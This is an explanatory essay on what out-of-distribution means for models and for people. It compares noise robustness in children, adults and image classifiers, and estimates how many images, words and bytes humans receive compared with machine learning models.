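# What counts as out-of-distribution for a person, and how to compare human and machine brittleness

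## What does "out-of-distribution" mean for a model?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) is a machine learning term for test inputs that come from a different source than the examples a model learned from. Models often do badly on such inputs, and researchers often contrast them with people. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compares human observers with three image classifiers (programs that assign a picture to a category) on photographs degraded in twelve ways, including blur, rotation and random noise. Both had to choose one of 16 categories for each picture, such as dog, car or chair. People and classifiers did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more robust to the other degradations, though in some cases only slightly, and under strong noise one classifier, ResNet-152, labelled almost every picture "bottle".

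When the researchers trained a new network directly on one kind of distortion, it beat the human observers on that kind by a large margin, but the gain did not carry over to other kinds. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two reached 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing one, where guessing gives 6.25%.

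Those networks are eight years old. Web-scale models, which learn from hundreds of millions or more items from the internet, may well have been trained on noisy and distorted pictures, so the same test may no longer be OOD for them. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) still counts robustness to noise, shifts and OOD data among human strengths and says that statistical AI struggles beyond its training distribution. Geirhos and colleagues grant that human vision has been exposed to many distortions, both in evolution and in a lifetime, but hold that it had no exposure at all to many of the exact ones in their test. To judge that claim, we first need to know what a lack of exposure means for a model, where the training data are at least a definite set of files.

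### Two distributions and the ways they differ

A learner's training examples are assumed to come from a training distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible example. In classification, an example is a pair made up of an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, such as "dog". Test examples likewise come from a test distribution. The classical assumption is that the two distributions are the same and that each example is drawn independently, abbreviated i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Researchers approximate this by collecting one dataset and splitting it at random into training and test sets.

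*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates the classic theorem of the 1980s: if a learner picks its hypothesis from a sufficiently limited class, and the hypothesis fits enough random examples perfectly, then with high probability it will err on only a small fraction of further examples from the same distribution. The theorem gives no guarantee for examples from another distribution.

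Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the test distribution. One can write the probability of a pair as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), that is, how often an input turns up, times how likely each label is given that input. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* sorts shifts by which part changes:

- Under covariate shift P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. A classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
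- Under label shift P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. A disease becomes more common, while the symptoms it causes stay the same.
- Under concept shift P(y | x) itself changes. The same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States.

Covariate shift can be hard for a model's developers to notice. The chapter describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had plenty of samples from patients, and it used blood from university students as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. Sick and healthy men of the same age would not differ in these ways.

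Researchers use these names differently. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers on language processing, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) use "label shift" for what the textbook calls concept shift. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. They note that testing under this kind of shift is difficult, because if the same input has one label in training and the opposite label in the test, it is unclear which answer would count as good generalization. Adding the missing context ("this is a mascara review") to the input turns the problem into a covariate shift, which has a right answer.

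No learner can be ready for every shift. Suppose the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight while the pictures stayed the same. Nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. *Dive into Deep Learning* concludes that robust learning is impossible without some assumption about how the training and test distributions relate, and *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) likewise holds that there is no general out-of-distribution machine. Any claim that a model is robust therefore applies only to some family of changes.

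### Rare inputs and impossible ones

An input can be unfamiliar to a model because it was rare in training or because it had no chance of occurring there. A rare input has low density, which is roughly how much probability the distribution puts near a given point, while an input that could not have occurred lies outside the distribution's support, the set of points with any probability at all.

The standard remedy for covariate shift can correct for inputs that were rare in training, but not for inputs that were absent. It weights each training example by the ratio of its test probability to its training probability. An input that makes up one in 1,000 of the training examples and one in ten of the test items gets a weight of 100. If its training probability is zero, the ratio is infinite. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of the classic theorem with the same limit. If everything that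 matters in the test was at least a hundredth as likely in training, a learner needs somewhat more than a hundred times as many examples for the same guarantee. If any of it had zero probability in training, the guarantee no longer holds.

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) tested this distinction in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. They enumerated millions of small arithmetic programs and trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to write a program from 1,000 input-output pairs. In the density generalization tests, the training and test programs came from the same space but with different frequencies. In the support generalization tests, the model trained on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of the space and then had to write programs from the outer 20%. Performance dropped by more than 30% when the test required programs with a structure outside the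 training support. Under density shifts, training on a more diverse set of programs raised the first-attempt success rate from about 10% to about 19%.

Voigt and colleagues could draw this line because they had built the whole space themselves. One cannot draw it from a sample alone. If something occurs once in a million examples, about nine in ten random samples of 100,000 will contain no instance of it, and those samples will look just like samples from a source where it never occurs.

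### One red pixel

A shift in distribution does not by itself determine whether a learner fails. Aaronson and colleagues show why with a deliberately trivial case. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which the top-left pixel happens to be red, and is then given a picture in which that pixel is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended hypothesis is x. A rival hypothesis is x XOR y, which equals 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1.

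| Picture | x | y | Answer of "x" | Answer of "x XOR y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel (training) | 0 | 0 | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel (training) | 1 | 0 | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel (test) | 0 | 1 | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel (test) | 1 | 1 | dog | cat |

Both hypotheses fit the training pictures perfectly, and a neural network can represent them about equally easily. On the new pictures, one is always right and the other is always wrong. More pictures with a red pixel would not help, because both hypotheses would fit them too. Nobody seriously expects a real classifier to fail in this way, but the classic theorem does not rule it out. Which hypothesis the network learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the same data equally well.

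The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this puzzle in 1946, before machine learning existed. He defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards. The green emeralds seen so far are equally good evidence that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. The usual reply is that "green" is simpler. Goodman answered that simplicity depends on which words one starts with. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date and green afterwards), green is the concept that changes on an arbitrary date.

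Aaronson and colleagues propose a preference for sparse hypotheses, which depend on as few features of the input as possible. The hypothesis x uses one feature and x XOR y uses two. They prove that a sparse hypothesis that fits enough training data will carry over to a new distribution, provided the two distributions match on every feature that either the truth or the hypothesis uses. Everything else may change arbitrarily. The features in the hypothesis have to match too because the learner may have picked up an extra feature that was constant in training, as the pixel was. The theorem still needs a world already divided into features, and Goodman could ask what justifies that division. A second version of the theorem, about combinations of features, relaxes this requirement somewhat. The result is useful for comparing robustness because it shows that a learner may succeed even when the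 two distributions have nothing in common overall, while a change in a single pixel can be enough to reverse every answer.

### Far from what?

OOD can be measured as a distance from the training data instead of a yes-or-no label, but that distance depends on which of many measures of similarity is used. The programs x + x and 2 × x always give the same result but differ in structure, so Voigt and colleagues computed two distances for their programs. For images, *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) separates looking like the training data from meaning the same thing. The two kinds of noise in the 2018 experiment show the same problem, since they look similar to people but are evidently far apart for the networks.

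The criterion used to select out-of-distribution images can change the conclusions of a comparison between training methods, as Madras and Zemel (2021) found in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*. They searched one large set of photographs for objects in unusual contexts, using two criteria. The first selected pictures that lacked things that normally accompany the object. For "airplane", it picked out the inside of a cabin, where no sky is visible. The second compared captions, and picked out a picture with plenty of sky but an odd scene overall. Both selections were harder than average for the classifiers.

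One seemingly neutral criterion is whether a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point. For three points on paper, the hull is a triangle. A new point inside the hull would be interpolation, and one outside it extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that practically every new point lies outside the hull when data has more than about 100 dimensions. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, preventing this takes about 2^(d/2)/d examples, according to a known theorem. That is about 11 trillion examples at d = 100, and a picture in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 150,528 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues also examined a trained network's internal representations of ImageNet pictures. When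 they kept 10 of the 512 dimensions at random, 90% of the test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30.

These test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so if "outside the hull" meant OOD, ordinary i.i.d. tests would be OOD too. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the activity in a network's last hidden layer varies along only a few dimensions, and that most test points lie inside the hull in this smaller space. But he found that being inside the hull was not the relevant criterion there either.

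An input can be far from the training data even when the data determine its answer. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports an example using a function that repeats at regular intervals. Of the queries far from the training data, 56.3% were repetitions of stretches the data had covered, and a formula inferred from the data answered those almost exactly. A group of six neural networks failed on them as badly as on queries whose answers the data did not determine, and a detector based on distance declined to answer either kind. Which inputs count as new therefore depends partly on what regularity the learner has found.

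### Brittleness, competence and performance

Brittleness, the opposite of robustness, is a large loss of performance under a change that leaves the right answer unchanged or still derivable. Someone who moves to another region and orders a soft drink by the wrong name has encountered a concept shift, and the mistake isn't a sign of brittleness unless they could have worked out the local name from the situation. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* describes a classifier of cats and dogs that confidently labels an airplane as one or the other. The classifier fails to notice that it has no correct label to give, which isn't brittleness either.

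Brittleness and OOD are also separate properties. A model can fail badly on inputs that were only rare in its training, or do well on inputs that could not have appeared there. Because brittleness is a loss of performance, it has to be measured against a baseline. A score of 40% on noisy pictures is a drop of 55 points for an observer who gets 95% on clean ones, but only 5 points for an observer who gets 45%.

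A measured loss need not reflect a lack of ability, because a system's performance under the conditions of a given test can fall short of its competence, which is what it can do in principle. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and then covered it with a noise pattern, to limit feedback processing in the brain, because the networks had none. Their human scores therefore measure performance at a glance. A network that had not been trained on uniform noise failed on it, while a network of nearly the same design scored above 70% after training on that noise. The failure therefore reflects how the first network was trained rather than a limit of the design.

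### What the term presupposes

To call a test OOD for a model, we need a known sample of the data the model learned from. Otherwise, we are guessing that the test differs from that data. Hupkes and colleagues call this "assumed shift", and they include studies where researchers did not check the training data or could not access it. Voigt and colleagues make the same complaint about large commercial models that write code, because nobody can measure how far a new problem is from the training data while that data is secret.

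Calling an input out-of-distribution also requires a clear separation between training and test data. For code models, this separation has often been incomplete because problems from well-known benchmarks appeared in the training data. A model that keeps learning while in use has no fixed boundary between the two.

A study should also state where its test items come from. They may come from a different natural collection, from a deliberate split of one collection (short sentences for training, long ones for the test), or from a program that generates them. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) object that "a difference in distribution" is too loose a definition, because researchers can make progress on one kind of OOD data and believe they have made progress on all kinds. They ask researchers to state the scope of the shift they studied.

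Finally, we need a measure of difference, chosen for a reason and preferably before we see the results. A small laboratory model can meet all four conditions. A commercial language model usually fails at least the condition that the sample be known. People keep no list of what they have seen and never stop learning, so they don't obviously meet any of the four.

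## What has a person been trained on, and how much?

Nobody can list everything a person has seen or heard, but we can describe what kind of data people receive and estimate how much. If a five-year-old recognises a chair in an image that is too noisy for a neural network, the child may have a better way of learning or may have had more data to learn from.

### One continuous stream

A classifier trained on ImageNet receives 1.28 million separate photographs in random order, then receives them again, often dozens of times. Language models also get their text in random order. Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* compares this to raising a baby on a browser that opens one random web page after another.

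A child sees one continuous stream from a single viewpoint. Most of what is in view now was also in view a second ago, so the assumption that examples are independent fails from the first day. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) lists content, style and amount as the differences between this stream and the millions or billions of still pictures that vision models learn from.

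People see many of the same things over and over, though never in exactly the same image. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) cites recordings from head-mounted cameras which show that toddlers see very few objects of a given category, but see them very often. A toddler might know dogs mainly from thousands of views of the family dog, while ImageNet has photographs of more than a hundred breeds. It isn't clear whether the many similar views help a child learn or are just a side effect of living in one place.

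People may also generate extra data for themselves. Huber and colleagues suggest that the brain recombines stored memories into new training examples during imagination and dreaming. A reader commenting on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on why people seem to need less data than models, objects that people replaying a memory aren't paying attention to the world, so the replay takes the place of new input. That objection is fair for daydreaming but not for sleep, when there is little new input to lose.

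People also choose part of their own data. They usually look where they expect to learn most, and a child who is puzzled by a toy can turn it over or ask about it. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) points out that much of the speech children hear comes from conversations in which they take part. Adults also often simplify what they say to children. Developers assemble most of a language model's training text in advance, although they now also train models on feedback about the models' answers.

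Almost none of a person's experience is recorded. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) uses SAYCam, a set of head-camera videos of individual children, and estimates that the footage amounts to about one week of a child's visual experience. Approximating what a child of two and a half has seen would take roughly a hundred times more footage. Researchers have since collected more video and trained models on it, but we can still only guess what any particular child saw outside the recordings.

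Finally, a person's training continues during the test. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, each child first saw 16 example pictures, did ten practice trials and looked at one distorted picture, which they were told somebody had spilled salt and pepper on. An adult who completed all 320 trials had seen 240 noisy pictures by the end, while the networks in the same study learned nothing during the test.

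### Children and distorted pictures

That experiment tested whether human robustness comes from a large amount of visual experience. If so, young children should be much less robust than adults, whereas robustness that comes mainly from a suitable inductive bias should appear early. Huber and colleagues collected 23,474 trials from 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 at schools in Bern, and from nine adults. They adapted the method Geirhos and colleagues used in their 2018 comparison, but showed each picture for 300 milliseconds instead of 200 and let participants answer by pointing to one of 16 icons, with no time limit. To keep the children interested, the researchers added role-play and rewards.

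Each participant took one of three tests. The first used salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of the pixels. The second used eidolons, distortions designed for vision research that make pictures look smeared. (The children heard that someone had left these pictures in the rain.) The third combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant.

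The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the weakest and the strongest level of each distortion. For the models, it also gives the number of photographs in the training set.

| Observer | Noise: none → strongest | Eidolon: weakest → strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 71 → 31 | 77 → 29 |
| Ages 7–9 | 91 → 45 | 91 → 43 |
| Ages 13–15 | 94 → 51 | 96 → 53 |
| Adults | 96 → 53 | 99 → 55 |
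| VGG-19 (1.28 million) | 98 → 8 | 96 → 10 |
| ResNeXt (1.28 million) | 99 → 8 | 99 → 26 |
| BiT-M (14 million) | 99 → 59 | 100 → 18 |
| SWSL (940 million) | 100 → 48 | 100 → 18 |
| SWAG (3.6 billion) | 100 → 76 | 100 → 23 |

Huber and colleagues conclude that robustness is essentially in place by the age of five. Under the strongest noise, children of 4 to 6 lost 40 percentage points and adults lost 43. The conclusion holds well for moderate noise. With 20% of the pixels changed, the youngest children kept 82% of their original score and adults kept 75%. At the strongest level, the children kept only 43% and adults 55% under noise, and 38% and 55% with eidolons. The youngest group was therefore somewhat more brittle than adults under severe distortion, but far less brittle under noise than the two networks trained on ImageNet.

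The youngest children scored lower on clean pictures largely because of a few categories. They recognised 36% of the undistorted clocks, against 97% for adults, but did almost as well as adults on airplanes. Huber and colleagues therefore think that children mostly add categories as they grow up and do not change how they see. The other measures support this. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the answer matched either, children of 4 to 6 chose the shape 88% of the time and adults 97%. The five models chose it between 8% and 57% of the time. Error consistency measures how far two observers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce, with 0 meaning chance and 1 perfect agreement. On noisy pictures it averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and models.

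The adult baseline is weak because only three adults took each test and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts. The selection of pictures also favoured people somewhat. To spare the children frustration, the researchers kept only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies.

More training data helped the models much more with noise than with eidolons. SWAG had by far the highest score under the strongest noise. Under the strongest eidolon distortion it scored 23%, about the same as ResNeXt, which was trained on almost 3,000 times fewer photographs. At the second-strongest level, SWAG beat ResNeXt by 69% to 50%. Each model was tested on only 80 pictures per level, so small differences mean little. Huber and colleagues note that huge training sets probably contain some pictures with common distortions such as blur, but are much less likely to contain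 anything like an eidolon. A larger training set may therefore help partly because it is more likely to include something that resembles the test.

### How many images has a child seen?

Huber and colleagues used fixations as the unit for comparing the children's experience with the models'. A fixation is a moment when the eyes hold nearly still and take in most of their information, and the researchers chose it as the closest thing to a photograph. When five-year-olds look at pictures, a fixation lasts about 390 milliseconds, or 2.56 a second. The researchers had no data from the same task for adults, so they extended the children's trend and estimated 3.42 a second.

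Counting every fixation as a new image probably gives too high a number, because someone who looks at the same wall for a minute hardly sees 150 different pictures. The researchers added three lower counts, which they describe as reasonable guesses, with a new image every second, every eight seconds or every minute. Their published figures only loosely match these rates. The one-a-minute count is the number of fixations divided by 60, which gives 4.2 million images for a five-year-old, although the waking time they assume contains only 1.7 million minutes. That waking time also works out at almost 15 hours a day from birth, while they cite 11.5 hours for children in their first year.

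A simpler estimate assumes 12 waking hours a day, which gives about 79 million waking seconds in five years and, at 2.56 fixations a second, about 202 million fixations. A network's training images can also be counted in two ways. ImageNet has 1.28 million different photographs, but ResNeXt went through them 90 times (each pass is called an epoch), so it processed about 115 million images, counting repeats.

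| A new image every… | Images seen by age five | Compared with 1.28 million photographs | Compared with 115 million presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixation | 202 million | 158 times as many | 1.8 times as many |
| second | 79 million | 62 times as many | about two thirds |
| eight seconds | 9.9 million | 8 times as many | about one twelfth |
| minute | 1.3 million | about the same | about one ninetieth |

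Depending on the unit, then, the child has seen 158 times as much as the network or about a ninetieth as much. Either count can be reasonable. A network can still learn from repeated presentations, because developers usually crop, flip or recolour the photographs so that each pass is slightly different. BiT-M and SWSL were about equally robust overall, although SWSL's collection was 67 times larger. The two networks were much closer in presentations, with 420 million and 978 million, which led Huber and colleagues to suspect that presentations matter more than distinct pictures. The equivalent question for a child is whether they still learn anything about cups when they look at the same cup for the five-hundredth time.

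SWAG, the largest model, was trained on more images than the adolescents had seen, whichever unit is used. Adolescents of 13 to 15 averaged 64.2% over the two stronger levels of both distortions, and SWAG averaged 65.9%. If every fixation counts as an image, the adolescents had seen 779 million. SWAG was trained on 3.6 billion photographs, each presented twice, for a total of 7.2 billion presentations, about nine times as many. Its distinct photographs alone outnumber the adolescents' fixations by more than four to one.

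SWAG and the adolescents had similar averages, but their scores on individual distortions differed. SWAG scored about 86% on the noisy pictures and 46% on the eidolons, while the adolescents scored about 62% and 66%, so a different mix of distortions would have put one of them well ahead. The adolescents reached their average with fewer images, but the model was not robust in the same way. SWAG dates from 2022, and many current systems learn from pictures and text together, so a count of images would cover only part of their training data.

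### How many words?

By every estimate, people take in fewer words than language models do. Frank estimates an upper bound of about a million words a month for the speech around a child, or 60 million by the age of five. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) gives a similar figure of about 10 million words a year for a child learning English. Children who grow up with much less speech around them may hear only a tenth of Frank's figure, or about 6 million words by five. Frank's upper bound for a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week is about 400 million words, heard and read.

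Frank compares these figures with the roughly 500 billion tokens that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learned from and the more than one trillion that Chinchilla, a 2022 model, learned from. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. He estimates that the models received up to 100,000 times as much language as children and at least 1,000 times as much as the most literate adults.

The gap has grown since then. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the training data of a current frontier model at tens of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens are about 7.5 trillion words, almost 19,000 times Frank's figure for the well-read 20-year-old and 125,000 times his upper bound for a five-year-old. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) also describes a difference of many orders of magnitude. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for language models, aims to remove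 this gap by limiting entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training data. The larger set is close to what a child hears by age 13, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*.

This gap remains under any reasonable unit, but a word does not come with the same amount of experience for both learners. A child who hears "cup" usually also sees a cup and reaches for it. A model that learns only from text has to work out what a cup is from the words around it. Frank lists this sensory context as one possible reason why children need so few words, along with conversation and what they inherit through evolution. He also warns that part of the difference may come from testing, because researchers tend to give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give language models complex ones.

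### How many bytes?

Adding sensory input to the count can reverse the result. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave while at Meta, LeCun (2024) assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about 10 bytes a second. That makes 20 megabytes a second and about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes in four years. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each has received 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, a child passes the model's total after about 300 hours awake and has received about 50 times as much data by age four.

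LeCun now gives different figures. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in which he put all the text on the internet at roughly 10^14 bytes and a four-year-old's visual input at about the same. His figure for text is five times the one in the 2024 lecture and his figure for the child is about a tenth of the earlier one, so the child's total is no longer larger. Over 16,000 hours, the child's new total implies a little under one byte a second for each nerve fibre instead of ten. If the true rate were another ten times lower, the child would have received less data than the model in the 2024 lecture.

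The total also depends on where along the visual pathway we count. The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* counts at the eye's 130 million light-sensitive cells instead of the optic nerve, and gets 162.5 megabytes a second, eight times LeCun's first rate. That adds up to 153 petabytes by the age of 30, though this includes time asleep at the same rate as time awake.

The number of raw bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. Most of a video barely changes from one frame to the next, while text is compact. LeCun accepts that the visual stream is redundant, but he argues that it contains a great deal about how the world works, such as how things fall and what happens when they collide. The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) counts one experience a second, which makes 47.3 million by the age of three for a child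 awake 12 hours a day. It compares this with the language model Llama 65B, which learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The two would be equal if one second of experience were worth about 30,000 tokens, but nobody knows whether it is.

The vast majority of the sensory data that reach the brain are visual, yet people blind from birth are about as capable as everyone else except at tasks that need sight. The reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* who objected to counting replay makes this point in the same comment, and proposes adding blind and deafblind people to the charts that compare human and machine data. Their totals would be tiny compared with those of sighted people, so most of LeCun's bytes can't be necessary for general intelligence. Those bytes may still matter for recognising objects in noisy pictures.

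### Does evolution count as training?

All these counts start at birth, but nobody is born a blank slate. Frank's evolutionary explanation for children's efficient learning is that natural selection shaped the brain before it encountered any data. Some researchers think infants have innate knowledge of objects, agents and events, while others think the brain's structure lets infants acquire this knowledge quickly.

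One could treat this inheritance as an earlier round of training. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most comparisons are unfair because they compare a person shaped by evolution and years of experience with a network that starts from random settings. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already had almost two decades of general training. If ancestral experience also counts as data, people have had far more of it than any estimate above suggests, though nobody can say how much.

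The alternative is to treat the genome as an inductive bias. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that much animal behaviour is innate and has to be encoded in the genome, which he called a "genomic bottleneck". A genome is far too small to specify every connection in a large brain, so it can only hold rules for growing one. He and his colleagues later built artificial networks on this principle, using a small network to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one. The larger network can then perform a task well without first being trained itself.

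The bottleneck is narrow. The human genome has about 3 billion letters drawn from an alphabet of four, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. At LeCun's original rate, the optic nerves carry that much in under 40 seconds.

But the small size of the genome doesn't prove that evolution isn't training. SWAG stores what it learned in 645 million numbers, which also take up much less room than its 3.6 billion photographs, and we still count the photographs as its training data. The difference in feedback is a better argument that evolution isn't training. A network gets corrections throughout training, based on individual examples. Natural selection depends on how many descendants an animal leaves, which is a very coarse measure of how well it saw during its life. Natural selection can favour eyes and brains that cope with darkness, rain and fog, and Huber and colleagues suggest that it favoured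 learning from little data for this reason. But it can't pass on the particular things that an ancestor saw. None of our distant ancestors saw salt-and-pepper noise or an eidolon on a screen, so any help that evolution gave the children in Bern must have been general.

Networks have this kind of inheritance too. For years, researchers kept the designs that did well on ImageNet and dropped the others, and nobody adds the discarded networks' training to ResNeXt's total. So we can consistently leave evolution out of a child's data count and list it under inductive bias, as long as we don't then claim that the child learned from scratch. We don't know how much of the children's robustness was inherited. The youngest participants were already four, and Huber and colleagues point out that separating evolution from experience would require following development through infancy, which they could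 not do with their test.

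## When is a task new to a person?

Before calling a test out-of-distribution for people, we have to define what makes it new to them. There are at least five ways to do this, and they give different answers even for simple cases such as an upside-down face, a photograph with salt-and-pepper noise, mirror-reversed text, or a bicycle whose front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebars right.

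| Definition | A task or item is new to a person if… | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Record | its kind makes up less than a chosen share of a sample of what people meet | head-camera video, or counts of words in text and speech |
| Reference group | less than a chosen share of people of the same culture, age or job have met its kind | a survey of the group |
| Surprise | the person's own expectations give it a probability below a chosen level | a measure of what the person expects just beforehand |
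| Transfer | it differs from the situation in which the person learned the skill (more difference means more novelty) | a known learning situation |
| Performance | people do worse on it than on ordinary items (a larger loss means more novelty) | scores on both kinds of item |

### By record

The record definition comes closest to what OOD means for a model, because it compares the test with a sample of data. Photographs covered in random black and white pixels would probably never appear in head-camera video of everyday life, and neither would a bicycle with reversed steering. Upside-down faces would appear occasionally, since children see people lying down and sometimes hang upside down themselves. The psychologists Bartlett and Searcy point out that people perceive faces poorly whether the face or the viewer is inverted. We therefore need to count faces by their orientation relative to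 the viewer, which a head camera captures fairly well.

Absence from a sample of a child's experience is weak evidence that something is new to the child, just as it is with a sample of a model's data. SAYCam's footage covers roughly a hundredth of a child's experience. If the child has met something 50 times, at random moments, there is a 60% chance that it never appears in footage of that length.

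Whether a task is new also depends on what we count. Word-frequency norms are tables of how often each word occurs in a large sample of text or speech. They don't record how the words looked in print, so by this measure "chair" is as familiar in mirrored print as in normal print. If we count letter shapes instead, many mirrored letters are new, but A, H and O look the same and a mirrored b looks like a d. The mirrored b is a concept shift, not just an unusual input, because a familiar shape now stands for a different letter.

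Counting how often a person has done a task also misses conflicts with what they have already learned. Someone who cycles every day and someone who has never cycled may both have no experience with reversed bicycles, but such bicycles are very hard to ride "especially if you already know how to ride a bike", according to the cycling site road.cc.

### By reference group

It is easier to find out what a group of people has experienced than to record one person's whole life. Most people rarely see upside-down faces, but anaesthetists see them every working day because they often stand behind the patient's head. Letterpress printers handle mirror-reversed type. People who grew up with analogue television saw something like salt-and-pepper noise whenever reception was bad, but most children today have never seen it. Only the reversed bicycle is new to almost every group.

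Mirrored text shows why the group matters. *Looking at Upside-Down Faces* (Yin, 1969) cites a 1942 experiment by Henle in which people who knew certain letters recognised them correctly more often than their mirror images. To someone who has never learned the alphabet, the ordinary letters are as unfamiliar as the reversed ones.

A group can also be less uniform than it seems. The participants in Yin's first experiment were students at summer schools around Boston, yet the men remembered pictures of airplanes better than the women did. Perhaps more of the men had looked closely at airplanes before, although Yin did not test this. Some people also have experience that cannot be inferred from their age or job. The science video-blogger Destin Sandlin spent eight months learning to ride a reversed bicycle, road.cc reports, so the task is no longer new to him.

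### By surprise

Surprise depends on what one person expects at one moment. Its usual measure is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the person gave the event beforehand. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. The event needs a fairly coarse description, such as "the next picture will be noisy", because any exact photograph is extremely improbable, even one of a familiar street.

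Something can stop being new in this sense within seconds. Noise no longer surprised the children in Bern once they had looked at the one example before the test, although they had still seen very little of it. Upside-down faces and mirrored text likewise stop being surprising after the first few items. A surprising thing can also be easy to recognise, such as a cup in the refrigerator.

Riding a reversed bicycle is still hard after an explanation has removed the surprise. Magnard, Macaulay and colleagues (2024), in *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle*, had 20 people who could ride a normal bicycle practise on a reversed one for ten minutes on each of eight weekdays. The researchers told and showed them how to steer it. Before the first session, the riders averaged 1.5 metres along a 20-metre path without putting a foot down, and nobody could ride the bicycle by the end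 of that day. After eight sessions, the average was 14.2 metres. The practice also made normal cycling worse. Of the five riders who made little or no progress on the reversed bicycle, four needed more attempts to ride the normal one on day nine than on day five.

The riders knew which way the wheel would turn, but their practised movements still followed the old rule. In the preprint *Learning a reversed bicycle disrupts predictive control*, Nietschmann and Franklin found a longer delay between the bicycle's lean and the rider's steering, which suggests that riders could no longer predict what the bicycle would do. If we counted these bodily predictions as expectations, the reversed bicycle would be very surprising even after the explanation. Researchers would then have to measure the predictions separately from the failure to ride, or the surprise definition would become the performance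 definition.

### By distance of transfer

Transfer means applying something learned in one situation to another. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, blame a century of inconclusive argument about "far" transfer on researchers who compared unlike cases. They propose nine dimensions along which the learning situation and the test can differ. Three concern content: what kind of skill the person learned, what change in performance the researchers look for, and how much the person has to remember. The other six concern context:

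- Knowledge domain, such as history or biology.
- Physical context, such as a classroom or an examination hall.
- Temporal context, or how much time has passed.
- Functional context, such as schoolwork or everyday life.
- Social context, such as working alone or in a group.
- Modality, such as speech or writing.

*The trouble with transfer* (Didau, 2016) mentions street children who did complex mathematics while selling goods but could not solve equivalent problems in a school setting. They were doing familiar arithmetic in a new place and for a new purpose. Some experiments control the learning situation and then test people in another domain. *Testing Enhances the Transfer of Learning* (Carpenter, 2012) describes one in which people read about bats and were later asked how an aircraft modelled on a bat's wing would differ from a traditional one. Those who had answered a question about bat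 and bird wings after reading did better on this later test than those who had only reread the text.

Without weights, the nine dimensions can't be combined into a single distance. One test is clearly farther from the training than another only if it differs at least as much on every dimension and more on at least one. Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate one overall effect for far transfer. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of research on brain training, mentions no official method for deciding whether a test measures near or far transfer and relies on general guidelines.

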